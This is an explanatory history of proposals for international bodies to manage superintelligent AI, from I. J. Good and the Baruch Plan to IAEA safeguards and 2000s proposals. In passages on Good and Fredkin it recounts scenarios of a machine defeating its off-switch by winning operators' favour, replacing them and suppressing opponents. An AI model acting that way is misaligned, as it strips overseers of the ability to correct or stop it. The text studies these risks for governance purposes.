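# Proposals for an international body to manage the dangers of superintelligent AI, from I. J. Good to 2026

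## What an international body for AI could be asked to do

Since the 1960s, scientists, companies, campaigners and governments have proposed international organisations to deal with machines more intelligent than people. The mildest proposals would have a group of experts read the research and report to governments. The strongest would give one organisation ownership of the world's most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) and forbid everyone else to build it.

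The proposals share several terms. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass every intellectual activity of any human. Some proposers also expect an intelligence explosion, in which abilities grow rapidly once machines design better machines. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Developers train one with an enormous amount of calculation, called compute, which they count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Because compute can be counted, many proposals set a threshold, a level of compute or capability that triggers a rule, an inspection or a meeting of states. Most proposers want a standing body, with continuing members, staff and a mandate, because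 a single conference cannot monitor a technology that changes every few months.

### The race problem

A government can regulate companies on its own soil, but it has much less control over companies abroad. A dangerous system built abroad may still harm its citizens. Ho and colleagues (2023) write in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that the dangerous capabilities of powerful general-purpose systems create what economists call global externalities, harms to people who had no part in the decision to build the systems.

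Competition makes this worse. In the example below, two countries, A and B, can each hold back their AI developers or let them race. The scores are invented and only their order matters, with 4 the best result for a country and 0 the worst.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| **A races** | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

Both countries do fairly well if both hold back, and badly if both race, because a race leaves little time for work on safety. But A scores higher by racing whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B holds back and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back is not enough on its own, because each side gains by breaking it.

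Inspection makes cheating less rewarding. Suppose inspectors discover a secret race in time with probability *p*, and the other country then races too, so that the cheating country ends with 1 instead of 4. Cheating then yields 4 − 3*p* on average, which is less than the 3 from keeping the agreement when *p* is above one third. An agreement that both countries have entered can therefore hold even with fairly poor inspectors. But inspection alone cannot get the two countries into the agreement, because a country that expects its rival to race from the start still does better by racing.

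Penalties go further, because they can make holding back the better choice whatever the rival does. If a body catches racers with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *F* on them, racing yields 4 − *pF* against a rival that holds back and 1 − *pF* against a rival that races. Holding back yields 3 and 0 respectively. Once *pF* is greater than 1, holding back is better in both cases, and neither country needs to trust the other. A penalty of 3 with an even chance of detection is enough. However, it is hard to find anyone able to impose *F* on a great power. Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator on atomic energy, saw the need for penalties in the speech that Atomic Archive reprints as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), where he said that before a country gives up a winning weapon, "it must have more than words to reassure it".

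Governments disagree about the scores, which this analysis takes as given. A government that thinks superintelligence is remote will see little harm in both countries racing. If a government fears a catastrophe, it might put −5 in the bottom right-hand cell instead of 1. The game then becomes chicken, in which each country would like to race while the other gives way, but neither wants to race if the other does. So even a body that only assesses evidence could matter, by changing what governments believe the scores to be.

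### Functions, in rising order of power

Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies and sorted them into seven models: scientific consensus-building, political consensus-building, coordination of policy, enforcement of restrictions, emergency response, joint research, and the distribution of benefits. Ho and colleagues use four: a commission to assess the science, an organisation to set standards and monitor them, a collaborative to spread access to the technology, and a joint project on safety research. Ranking the functions by how much power states hand over is more useful for judging how much governments would have to accept under a proposal. From least to most power, a body can assess evidence, convene states, set standards, inspect, license or prohibit, and own and run the technology itself.

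**Assessing evidence** is the least demanding task. A scientific panel would do this for governments, with no power to make or enforce rules. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations (UN) agencies set up in 1988. It does no research of its own. Scientists review published work, and governments then approve the summary line by line, which makes it awkward for them to disown the findings later. Maas and Villalobos quote its motto, to be "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive", and report doubts about copying the IPCC for AI. Almost two decades of international assessments preceded the IPCC, and researchers agree less about some AI risks than climate scientists do about climate risks. Climate scientists also have rich data, while researchers who study digital technology often cannot get access to such data.

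**Convening** can begin without governments. The Pugwash conferences, first held in Nova Scotia in 1957, brought scientists from both sides of the Cold War together to discuss nuclear weapons. They came as private individuals, so they could explore ideas and take them home without committing anyone. Governments have their own forums, such as the G7 and G20 groups of large economies and the yearly conferences under the UN climate treaty. Maas and Villalobos write that founders of such forums must choose between openness and speed. A forum open to all may be slow and agree only on the minimum everyone accepts, while a small club moves faster but leaves out states whose absence can make the result fail. For AI, the difficult question is whether to include China.

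**Setting standards** means writing rules that states then apply through their own law, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air travel. Restricting trade can give such a body more force than it seems to have. Trager and colleagues, in a proposal that Maas and Villalobos summarise, would have an international organisation certify whole jurisdictions. Members would put up trade barriers against any jurisdiction that was uncertified or used AI from an uncertified one. Customs officers would impose the penalty *F* in the table, and states would police their own developers without giving foreign inspectors access to industrial secrets. This works only if the certified markets are too valuable to lose, which is less clear for the United States or China than for anyone else.

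**Inspection** is the first of these functions that involves sending outsiders into a country to look. It is one form of verification, which covers the methods parties to an agreement use to check that the others keep it. Other methods include checking satellite pictures and suppliers' records.

**Licensing and prohibition** take the decision to proceed away from the developer. Under licensing, a developer needs the body's consent before it acts. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants to require an international agency's approval for every training run above a certain size. Under a prohibition, the body cannot give consent at all. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants under a treaty that bans a whole class of weapon, is a working example, and Maas and Villalobos count it among the precedents that writers on AI have neglected.

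**Ownership** is the highest of these roles. A joint laboratory would be a single, internationally owned organisation that develops the most advanced AI on behalf of its members. Proponents often call this a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954. CERN's members pay roughly according to national income for machines that none of them would readily build alone. The laboratory publishes its results, and its convention keeps it out of military work. CERN has no monopoly, and any country may build its own accelerator. A joint laboratory meant to end an AI race would need a monopoly, and the precedent for that is the Baruch Plan.

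Two of the seven models do not belong to any one step in this order. A body for emergencies would warn of accidents and coordinate the response, which a weak organisation can do as well as a strong one. A body that shares benefits would raise the reward for holding back. Stafford and Trager, whose argument Maas and Villalobos recount, think such a bargain is most likely when one country is clearly ahead. The other countries then have little hope of winning, so they gain by accepting a share of the technology, and the leader gains because they stop trying to catch up. The argument is much weaker when two countries are almost level.

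States also do not have to create a new body. They can regulate at home and let the effects spread through trade, apply existing international law to AI, or extend the mandate of an existing agency. Maas and Villalobos warn that governments have in recent years favoured these easier routes, and that people who draw analogies with organisations founded decades ago may underestimate how much conditions have changed.

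### The Baruch Plan

The first serious attempt to put a dangerous technology under international ownership came within a year of Hiroshima. An American committee under Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, took advice from a board chaired by David Lilienthal, whose physicist was Robert Oppenheimer. Their report of March 1946, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, relied less on inspection than on a body of scientists and administrators who would run the plants and hold the materials needed to make a bomb. Bernard Baruch adopted most of this plan and added punishment for violators. On 14 June 1946 he proposed to the UN Atomic Energy Commission an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security, license and inspect the rest, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives.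 Ownership was meant to make inspection easier, because if only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, finding anyone else running one would prove a violation. Baruch reckoned that a state which seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left no time for long debate, so he wanted no great power to have a veto over punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the system of control was working.

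Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order, with a convention to ban atomic weapons first and measures to make sure states observed it second, so each government was asking the other to hold back first. Gromyko also refused to give up the veto over sanctions, although by December he accepted that inspectors could make their working decisions by majority, as Kihss (1946), in *1946: Creating the Postwar World*, reported from the meeting. On 30 December the commission adopted a report built on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining; the Australian Delegation to the United Nations' cable home (1946) gives the same count and date. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the Council never adopted the plan. The Department of Energy describes the plan as a dead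 letter by early 1947.

Better drafting probably would not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which introduces papers from Stalin's personal archive, quotes Gromyko as saying forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his. The Americans disagreed among themselves about the veto but never considered concessions on the rest. If Gromyko was right, each government preferred, at least on the terms available, that both have the bomb rather than neither. They were therefore not in the prisoner's dilemma shown in the table, and inspection could not have solved the problem.

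### What the atomic energy agency does instead

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which states created in 1957, leaves nuclear plants under national control and checks what happens in them. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), it is the model people turn to most readily when they propose an AI body to monitor and verify. Critics dispute whether AI resembles nuclear material closely enough for the model to apply.

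The agency uses accounting, monitoring and inspection, together called safeguards, to make sure that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards explained*, a state accepts safeguards by signing an agreement, and the agency then works through a yearly cycle of gathering information, inspecting and drawing conclusions. The core of the work is bookkeeping, in which the state declares what material it has and where, and inspectors compare the declaration with the stock. They count and weigh items, measure their radiation and take samples for the laboratory. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved anything.

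Checking declared nuclear material catches a state that misuses it. To look for a secret plant, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) needs a second agreement with the state, the Additional Protocol, which gives it more information and access to more places. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field. For 75 states that had accepted the protocol, it concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For 61 others that had accepted it, the agency could reach that conclusion only about declared material, because it was still looking for undeclared activity.

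The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises as nuclear powers accept safeguards voluntarily, and the agency inspects only selected facilities there. An AI body that copied this exemption would defeat most of its purpose, since the leading developers are in the United States and China, two of the five. The safeguards system also grew slowly. Maas and Villalobos cite critics who point out that the agency got its first safeguards document in 1961, its central role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons with the 1968 treaty, and the Additional Protocol only in 1997, forty years after it was founded.

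Under the IAEA's Statute, inspectors who find a breach report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of a few dozen member states. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The agency can withdraw its help and suspend a member's privileges, but harsher measures are left to the Security Council.

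Iran is the current test. In June 2026 the European Union noted with concern that the IAEA could not verify Iran's previously declared stock of highly enriched uranium (*EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026). On 9 September the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years (Gauquelin and Zappei, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Russia and China, which both have a veto in the Council, cast two of the three votes against.

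## I. J. Good's association and the Villa Serbelloni meeting, 1962–1979

The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1962 that the United Nations should control the world's most intelligent machine. Bernard Baruch had asked it to take charge of atomic energy sixteen years earlier. Good had been a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. The film-maker James Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good worked there beside Alan Turing, and that the two played chess and talked about intelligent machines.

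### One machine under the United Nations

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good supposed that the main problem would be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, but one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only slightly more again. Its makers could then educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Science would then advance faster than ever before. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might reach a ceiling, but he thought there was probably none.

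Good expected the machines' successes to cause trouble. If they eliminated disease there would be too many people, and if they designed efficient robots there would be too few jobs, so they would have to advise governments on both problems. He was cheerful about this, writing that as long as the advice was sensible and came out of "impressive status-acquiring boxes", people would at last have an effective *deus ex machina*, the god who resolves the plot at the end of a play.

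The proposal for international control takes up two short paragraphs of the essay. Good thought it desirable to have only one of these "oracles" eventually, under United Nations control, because several machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he supposed that the machines could hold a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and would presumably decide to connect themselves into one. He called this "a possible route to world government".

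Good did not say which part of the United Nations would run the machine, who would put questions to it, or how two rival governments would agree to hand it over. He left that last step to the machines, which would negotiate the kind of agreement the Americans and Russians had failed to reach over the Baruch Plan.

This works only if the machines do not share the rivalry of the people who built them. Good wrote that they would need to be properly "motivated", and a government racing to get ahead of an enemy would be unlikely to motivate its machine to give up the lead. If the machines merged against their governments' wishes, it is hard to see why they would obey the United Nations.

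Other writers imagined the same rivalry ending much worse. In 1966 a writer named Cade argued that any major nation led by a superior machine would soon dominate the world, so the others would have to hand their own affairs to machines or submit. Cade also expected a world government, but in the form of a dictatorship. Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2012), includes the passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI risk. The timeline also lists Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus*, from the same year, in which the superpowers race to build superintelligent computers and one of the computers takes over the planet.

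### The ultraintelligent machine

Good's best-known paper grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. He finished a draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964, according to his own note, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces. The paper appeared in the series *Advances in Computers*, in 1965 according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* and in 1966 according to other citations.

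Good (1966) began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He argued that it would lead to an intelligence explosion. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than people can. The machines it designed would be better designers still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

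Good also thought that builders would have no sensible reason to stop at human-level intelligence. He considered a machine with only ordinary human intelligence a waste of money, since people can already produce human brains by having children. He wrote that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. If he was right, a country that agreed to stop at human level could easily and cheaply break the agreement.

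Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make. Barrat points out that writers who quote this tend to leave off the condition at the end of the sentence, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. This is an odd safeguard, because people could rely on the machine's instructions for controlling it only if it was already under control or happened to be friendly.

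Good had already written about the danger in 1959. In a passage that lukeprog reproduces, he said that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In the later paper he again mentioned that the human race might become redundant. But the historian Rosamund Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, observes that ethical problems were secondary in that paper, and that Good was mainly interested in theories that might help someone build the machine.

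### The association of 1970

Good, by then at the Virginia Polytechnic Institute, surveyed the future of computers in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970). The paper sorted computers into thirteen generations, the last five of which did not yet exist, and briefly discussed many future uses. Good repeated his prediction of an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, and this time he also suggested that people start an association for dealing with the dangers.

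His argument for doing so, which lukeprog quotes, was that even a small chance of such a machine arriving soon justified thinking about it, because the repercussions would be enormous, good or bad. Good gave no figures in that passage, but the 1970 world population of about 3.7 billion can illustrate his reasoning. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everyone is, on average, a loss of 3.7 million lives, and a discussion group costs very little by comparison. Good hoped that by 1980 people would have thoroughly discussed "the implications and the safeguards". He wrote that "an association for considering it should be started", and that this was his main reason for raising the matter.

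In that sentence Good did not name the association or say who should join it, what powers it should have or whether it should be international. Its purpose is also a little uncertain. An association "for considering" the matter would be a learned society, or at most something like the Pugwash meetings of scientists on nuclear weapons, but the paper's abstract has the phrase "dealing with the dangers", which could mean a good deal more. Good was also thinking about international cooperation, since the same abstract mentions a plan for "press-button peace" in which countries would cooperate by computer, but he lists that plan separately from the association. His 1970 proposal for a group of people who would talk about safeguards was much more modest than the idea in his 1962 essay of a United Nations machine that might lead to world government.

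Good wanted the talk to start early because he doubted that humans could keep an ultraintelligent machine in check by standing ready to switch off its power, as some people had suggested. He replied with a story in which nobody ever switches it off. The machine recommends that its operators be well paid and chosen from older men, who will not worry about losing their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if that fails, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people would have to keep an eye on the machine's motivation, "just as we should with politicians".

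Force appears only at the end of this story. Until then the machine influences people through advice they take, and people would build such a machine because its advice was worth taking. The same steps would work on the officials who were to control the single oracle in Good's 1962 essay. An international body that ran a superintelligent machine and asked it for help with staffing and budgets would be in the same position as Good's well-paid older men. Before switching the machine on, the body's founders would have to decide who may take its advice and on what subjects.

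Hardly anyone took up the idea of an association. Good had proposed it in a thirteen-page survey of computing in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*, which few computer scientists probably read. The survey seems to have been briefly famous for a hint about his secret wartime work with Turing. Donald Michie, whom Good called his best friend at Bletchley Park, was then planning a meeting on the social effects of intelligent machines. According to Powell, the paper by Good that Michie selected for it was the older one on the ultraintelligent machine. Nobody seems to have argued with Good about an association, whereas governments had argued over the Baruch Plan before they abandoned it.

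### Good's change of mind

In 1982 Good was still inclined to let the machine solve the problem. In another passage that lukeprog quotes, he wrote that philosophers had failed for 2,500 years to settle the questions that anyone designing an ethical machine would need to answer. He did not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it those questions.

By 1998 Good had given up hope that people could control the machines. That year, when he was eighty-two, the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. His assistant and friend Leslie Pendleton kept a copy and gave it to Barrat after Good's death. In it Good recalled that he had opened his famous paper by saying that human survival depended on the early construction of the machine, and said he now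 suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought that "we are lemmings" and that people could not prevent the machines from taking over "because of international competition".

Good's views changed less than Barrat suggests. Barrat had always counted him among the optimists and treats this as a late U-turn, but Good had named extermination as a possible outcome in 1959 and had told the story of the useless power switch in 1970. By 1998 he had changed his estimate of the odds, and the reason he gave was the race problem. In 1962 he had expected two rival machines, one American and one Russian, to cooperate. In 1998, with the Cold War over, he thought that competition between countries would defeat any attempt at control. In the lines Barrat prints, Good does not mention an association or the United Nations.

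### Ten men on Lake Como

Michie's meeting took place from 11 to 15 June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni, a Rockefeller Foundation conference centre on Lake Como in Italy. Powell reconstructs it from archives that historians had not used before. Michie, a codebreaker turned geneticist who then ran the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception at Edinburgh, spent almost two years persuading the foundation to pay for it. In April 1971 he told the foundation that the meeting would cover threats such as unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's image of their own minds. He wanted to call it "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker". By the time the participants arrived, the title had become "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research", which no longer mentioned the researchers' responsibility.

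Michie took the themes from Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had helped found his department and then left for Bristol. Gregory, who did not come to Italy, had argued in a 1971 paper that the social effects of machines often have origins that nobody notices. His example was horse-drawn buses, which led builders to put up poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and residents fell ill. He also discussed a machine that acted as a judge, and insisted that such questions were moral and that counting outcomes could not settle them.

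Ten men attended the Villa Serbelloni meeting, nearly all of them from the small field of AI research. One was John McCarthy, who had run the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College where the field got its name. The historian Margaret Boden later wrote that he refused to attend because it was too soon to speculate, but Powell found that he was there as an expert speaker. Cordell Green came from Stanford, Peter Landin from Queen Mary College in London and John Alan Robinson from Syracuse. Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor worked for Xerox in Palo Alto, Peter Will for IBM and Takayasu Ito for Mitsubishi Electric.

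The only outsider was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie brought as "lay assessor". Michie's wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, also came. Michie insisted she was a proper member of the conference, but the villa's director, William Olson, grouped her with the other wives as "non-conferees". Green left her out of his outline of the discussions, so historians cannot tell what she contributed. Olson concluded that the group badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

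Michie asked each participant to fill in the same questionnaire on the first day and again on the last. He asked how soon, on a scale from five to fifty years, machines would reach roughly the intelligence of an adult human, and how soon the research would have significant industrial uses. He also asked whether human intellectual and cultural life would waste away, improve or stay the same, and whether the risk of an ultimate "take-over" was significant. Michie later sent the same questions to sixty-seven British and American computer scientists and published a graph of their forecasts in *Nature*. He hoped that someone would eventually find an objective way to predict how fast machine intelligence would develop and how it would affect society.

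The list of dangers in Green's outline is broad for 1972. People might lose their freedom as they handed decisions to machines, or lose control because they could no longer understand the systems they had built. Automatic networks that ran cities might disregard human values. Megalomaniacs might use intelligent machines to gain power, and elected governments might use them to watch, persuade and coerce their own citizens. The group also feared "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence". Twenty-six years later, Good blamed such competition for making a takeover unpreventable. The participants classed the prospect of people merging with computers into "mixed societies" as "controversial as to whether good or bad", rather than as a danger.

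They also discussed how to guard against the megalomaniacs. The state could monitor and control access to large databases, and someone could identify the critical links in society where monitoring would be useful. To address loss of control, the group proposed more research on programs that could understand other programs and systems that could understand other systems. Computers might also filter and check new policy proposals. That November, Michie also proposed auditing procedures for computer programs, and programs that would teach people how to use intelligent systems.

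The countermeasures that Powell reports are laws for one country to pass or software for researchers to write. None addresses the competition between countries, which was the only danger on the participants' list that needed an international body. A national government could keep a tyrant away from its own databases, but it could do little about a foreign laboratory, and the participants came from three countries that would be competing.

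In a joint conclusion signed at the end, the participants acknowledged that computer science and automation were already having "a wide range of increasingly important social consequences". They called for no action on these consequences, because they thought machine intelligence itself would need more time to develop "to any significant degree". They did not commit to any further work on the subject.

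### Michie's attempts to continue

Michie tried to carry on regardless. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study of the social implications of machine intelligence research. He would consult the same ten people, along with expert witnesses on education and politics, which he admitted they had treated superficially in Italy. Balfour warned him that the others showed "rather little support". The plan came closer than anything else in the period to the association Good had asked for, since a group with its own budget would have met repeatedly for two years to think about the implications of the machines.

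Michie also tried to bring the group together on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he failed to get enough money and participants. By then his main correspondent on the subject was Balfour, the one man at Lake Como who did not work in the field. Michie began to look elsewhere for what he called "broadening influences". He invited to Spetsai the Oxford historian Michael Hurst and Shirley Williams, a minister in the Labour government who later joined the board of an AI laboratory Michie founded in Glasgow. He separated the planned meeting from the larger Machine Intelligence Workshop, partly because the researchers there were not interested.

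Michie made his last attempt at an international discussion at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977, where he again raised the social implications of AI research and argued for collaboration between East and West. He also wrote to Balfour about the importance of meeting on "neutral soil". Physicists had been doing this through the Pugwash conferences for twenty years, but they had begun after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and computer scientists in 1977 had no comparable event to point to. Michie also proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh with a segment on the social aspects of AI. He recommended a single text for preliminary reading, a survey of expert forecasts much like his own.

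### Was it too early?

Powell thinks the men who said it was too early to speculate were being disingenuous. They had spent five days speculating and had filled in a questionnaire about the next fifty years. She says they were reluctant to act because they feared for their funding and had faith in their own research.

The evidence about funding mostly concerns Michie. The applied mathematician James Lighthill was then reviewing British AI research for the government. His report, submitted in 1972 and published in 1973, advised moving money from "building robots" to biomedical and industrial applications, and it was especially critical of Michie, who knew what to expect before the meeting. Powell compares the 1971 plans, which mention only threats, with Green's 1972 outline, which gives roughly equal weight to benefits and risks. The benefits in the outline include a richer mental life for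 ordinary citizens, computer aids for artists and composers, and an "overwhelming" contribution to scientific understanding. She suggests that Michie widened the agenda because he now had to defend his field.

Fear of losing funding after Lighthill's report doesn't easily explain why the group asked for no action. The dates fit, and a man trying to save his laboratory has good reason not to publish a list of its dangers. But Michie, who had the most to lose, was the one who kept asking for more meetings, and most of the others worked in America or for companies, where a British report could do them little harm. Powell does point to a wider decline in public money for basic research in both Britain and America, and she leaves the question of how fear and faith combined in each man's case to further research.

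Faith in AI explains McCarthy's position better. In the speech he prepared for the meeting, he wrote that "with AI we will understand the consequences of alternate policies much better" than people did in 1972. If so, it made sense to wait, because researchers writing rules in 1972 would have to guess about machines that did not exist, but if they waited, they could use the machines to help. Powell calls this optimism speculative, and it was, given how little the machines of the day could do, but McCarthy may have been sincere.

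McCarthy was also right in one respect, because technical safeguards designed in 1972 would have suited the wrong machines. Programs then mostly manipulated symbols according to rules that people had written. Researchers later largely abandoned that approach for neural networks, which learn from examples, and Powell notes that the harms the group predicted came about through methods it had not considered. Good had more of an inkling than most, since his 1962 essay suggests building networks like those of the brain and training them by reward. The political dangers on Green's list, however, depend on what machines can do and hardly at all on how they work. Tyranny and cut-throat competition follow from a powerful machine of any design, so the group could have discussed what to do about them without knowing any more computer science.

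Good and McCarthy were partly arguing about different things. Good argued that a small chance of something enormous deserves attention now. That is correct, but it does not show that an association in 1970 would have improved the outcome, which McCarthy doubted. The answer depends on how long the preparations take compared with how much warning there will be. Scientists could learn about the machines fairly quickly once the machines existed, but international arrangements take longer. The International Atomic Energy Agency was forty years old before it got its Additional Protocol. Anyone who wanted such an organisation to be ready for the first superintelligent machine could not wait until people agreed that the machine was near.

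### Fredkin's reply

Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued more bluntly against waiting when he spoke to Pamela McCorduck for her 1979 history of the field, *Machines Who Think*. He said his colleagues advised him not to make his pitch until it was more obvious that artificial intelligences were coming, but he thought that "by then it'll be too late". He expected that once the machines began to get smart, they would do in hours what had taken human societies tens of thousands of years. If this happened at Stanford, he said, the laboratory there, rather than the United States, might suddenly have immense power.

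Fredkin also objected to McCarthy's plan to ask the machine what to do. The plan assumes that the right people build the machine first, and they might not. He didn't trust the power switch either, because a machine that smart could make sure that nobody wanted to use it, for instance by occasionally providing a cure for a disease. Good had made the same argument with a longer story, and it applies equally to his own hope that a docile machine would explain how to control it.

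Fredkin was more pessimistic than almost every later proposer of an international body about whether anyone could stop the technology. Hardware that had cost five million dollars twenty years earlier now cost five dollars, he said, and a paper boy would soon be able to save up for everything he needed. Governments could not license computers, he argued, and the only measure that might keep the machines from appearing was to make using electricity a capital offence everywhere at once. A mad scientist might be at work in the mountains of Ecuador, and society would need another artificial intelligence to find him and protect itself.

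So far he has been wrong about the hardware. Calculation did become cheaper, much as he said, but the builders of the most capable systems used the savings to do far more of it, and training a frontier model now takes more compute than an ordinary person could afford. Later proposals could therefore call for compute thresholds and for inspectors to look for large computers. His objection would regain its force if people found a way to build dangerous systems with very little compute.

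Fredkin thought researchers should develop AI in whatever way promised to be best for all of society. He did not think they should stop, because someone else would carry on, and he was sure the Russians were working on it "like crazy". He found few allies. Some colleagues admitted he was right but told him it would be a disservice to say so. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, was more sympathetic, and told McCorduck that a certain number of people should worry about whether AI would turn out to be a huge disaster or one of the best events in the universe. In 1984 Fredkin took the matter to the Soviet Union, where he and Guri Marchuk, the head of the state ministry for science and technology, planned a meeting between AI specialists from America, Europe and Japan and their counterparts from the socialist countries.

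## Proposals between 2000 and 2018

After Fredkin's approach to the Soviet government in 1984, few people proposed an international body for intelligent machines until the end of the century. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, revived the subject with an essay in Wired in April 2000. Joy had spent his career designing processors and software, and wrote that he had never felt he was building anything intelligent. Progress in electronics at the scale of single molecules changed his mind. He now expected that by 2030 people would build computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought that would be enough for an intelligent robot, and that robots able to copy themselves would soon follow.

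### Relinquishment or regulation

Joy also feared genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the construction of machines from individual molecules. Their products might copy themselves too, so a single accident could spread across the world. His remedy, which he called relinquishment, was for people to stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit their pursuit of the knowledge behind them. The United States had unilaterally given up biological weapons, partly because other countries and terrorists could easily copy any weapon it invented, and Joy found this encouraging. He also read the report behind the Baruch Plan as a kind of relinquishment, in which states would have handed nuclear weapons work to an international agency.

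Joy wrote that such a promise would be difficult to verify because inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from legitimate work. In 1945 people could separate military from commercial nuclear technology fairly well and detect bomb tests by their radioactivity, but the new technologies were commercial from the start. Joy wanted a verification regime like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would get new legal protection for their trade secrets in return for allowing inspections. Scientists would adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and report violations even at high personal risk.

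The Register (2000) judged Joy's proposed verification regime not very practical. The larger problem was that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union had secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing it. Diplomats were negotiating an inspection system when Joy wrote, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

Joy asked the American Academy of Arts and Sciences to extend its work with the Pugwash conferences to the new technologies. He thought the conferences had started about fifteen years too late to stop the nuclear arms race. His request was close to what Good had wanted in 1970, an association for discussing the dangers. Joy did not propose an organisation to do the inspecting.

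The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that the technologies were inevitable and, in *Promise and Peril* (2000), recommended ethical guidelines and oversight instead. An article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* argued that giving up whole fields would drive the work underground, leaving terrorists and other irresponsible people with all the expertise.

James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, agreed with Joy about the danger. He first replied to Joy in 2001 and later made his case for regulation at length in the chapter *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007). He argued that governments had never managed to prohibit a whole technology that also had peaceful uses. He added that a ban would stop the research that produces vaccines and other defences, leaving people with fewer tools to deal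 with natural plagues and asteroids.

Hughes wanted international agreements enforced by agencies that would carry out surveillance within countries and across borders. Violations would trigger penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. He admitted that inspectors would have little to visit, since he thought the idea of a "facility" made no sense for AI. The companies and public bodies that already tracked computer viruses would instead work with police and cyberwarfare agencies to watch for machines that had begun to act on their own. Governments would pay for research into defences, partly with a special tax on the firms that profited from the technology.

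Hughes rejected Joy's ban because states would not accept it, but his own evidence suggests that they would not accept the agencies he proposed either. The United States and Russia had refused "anytime, anywhere" inspections even in their nuclear treaties of the 1990s. Hughes conceded that powerful transnational agencies might sound as quixotic as Joy's ban. He answered that a global popular movement would have to force governments to create the agencies before the threats emerged, because "we really have no other choice".

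### The AI Nanny

Hughes's system would have been highly automated, but people would still have run it. Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), suggested giving the job to an AI instead. AGI means a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Goertzel made the suggestion in a 2011 magazine article, *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, and again in a 2012 journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*. The Singularity is a name for the upheaval that would follow the arrival of machines far more intelligent than people. Goertzel wanted to delay it until people knew how to make it go well.

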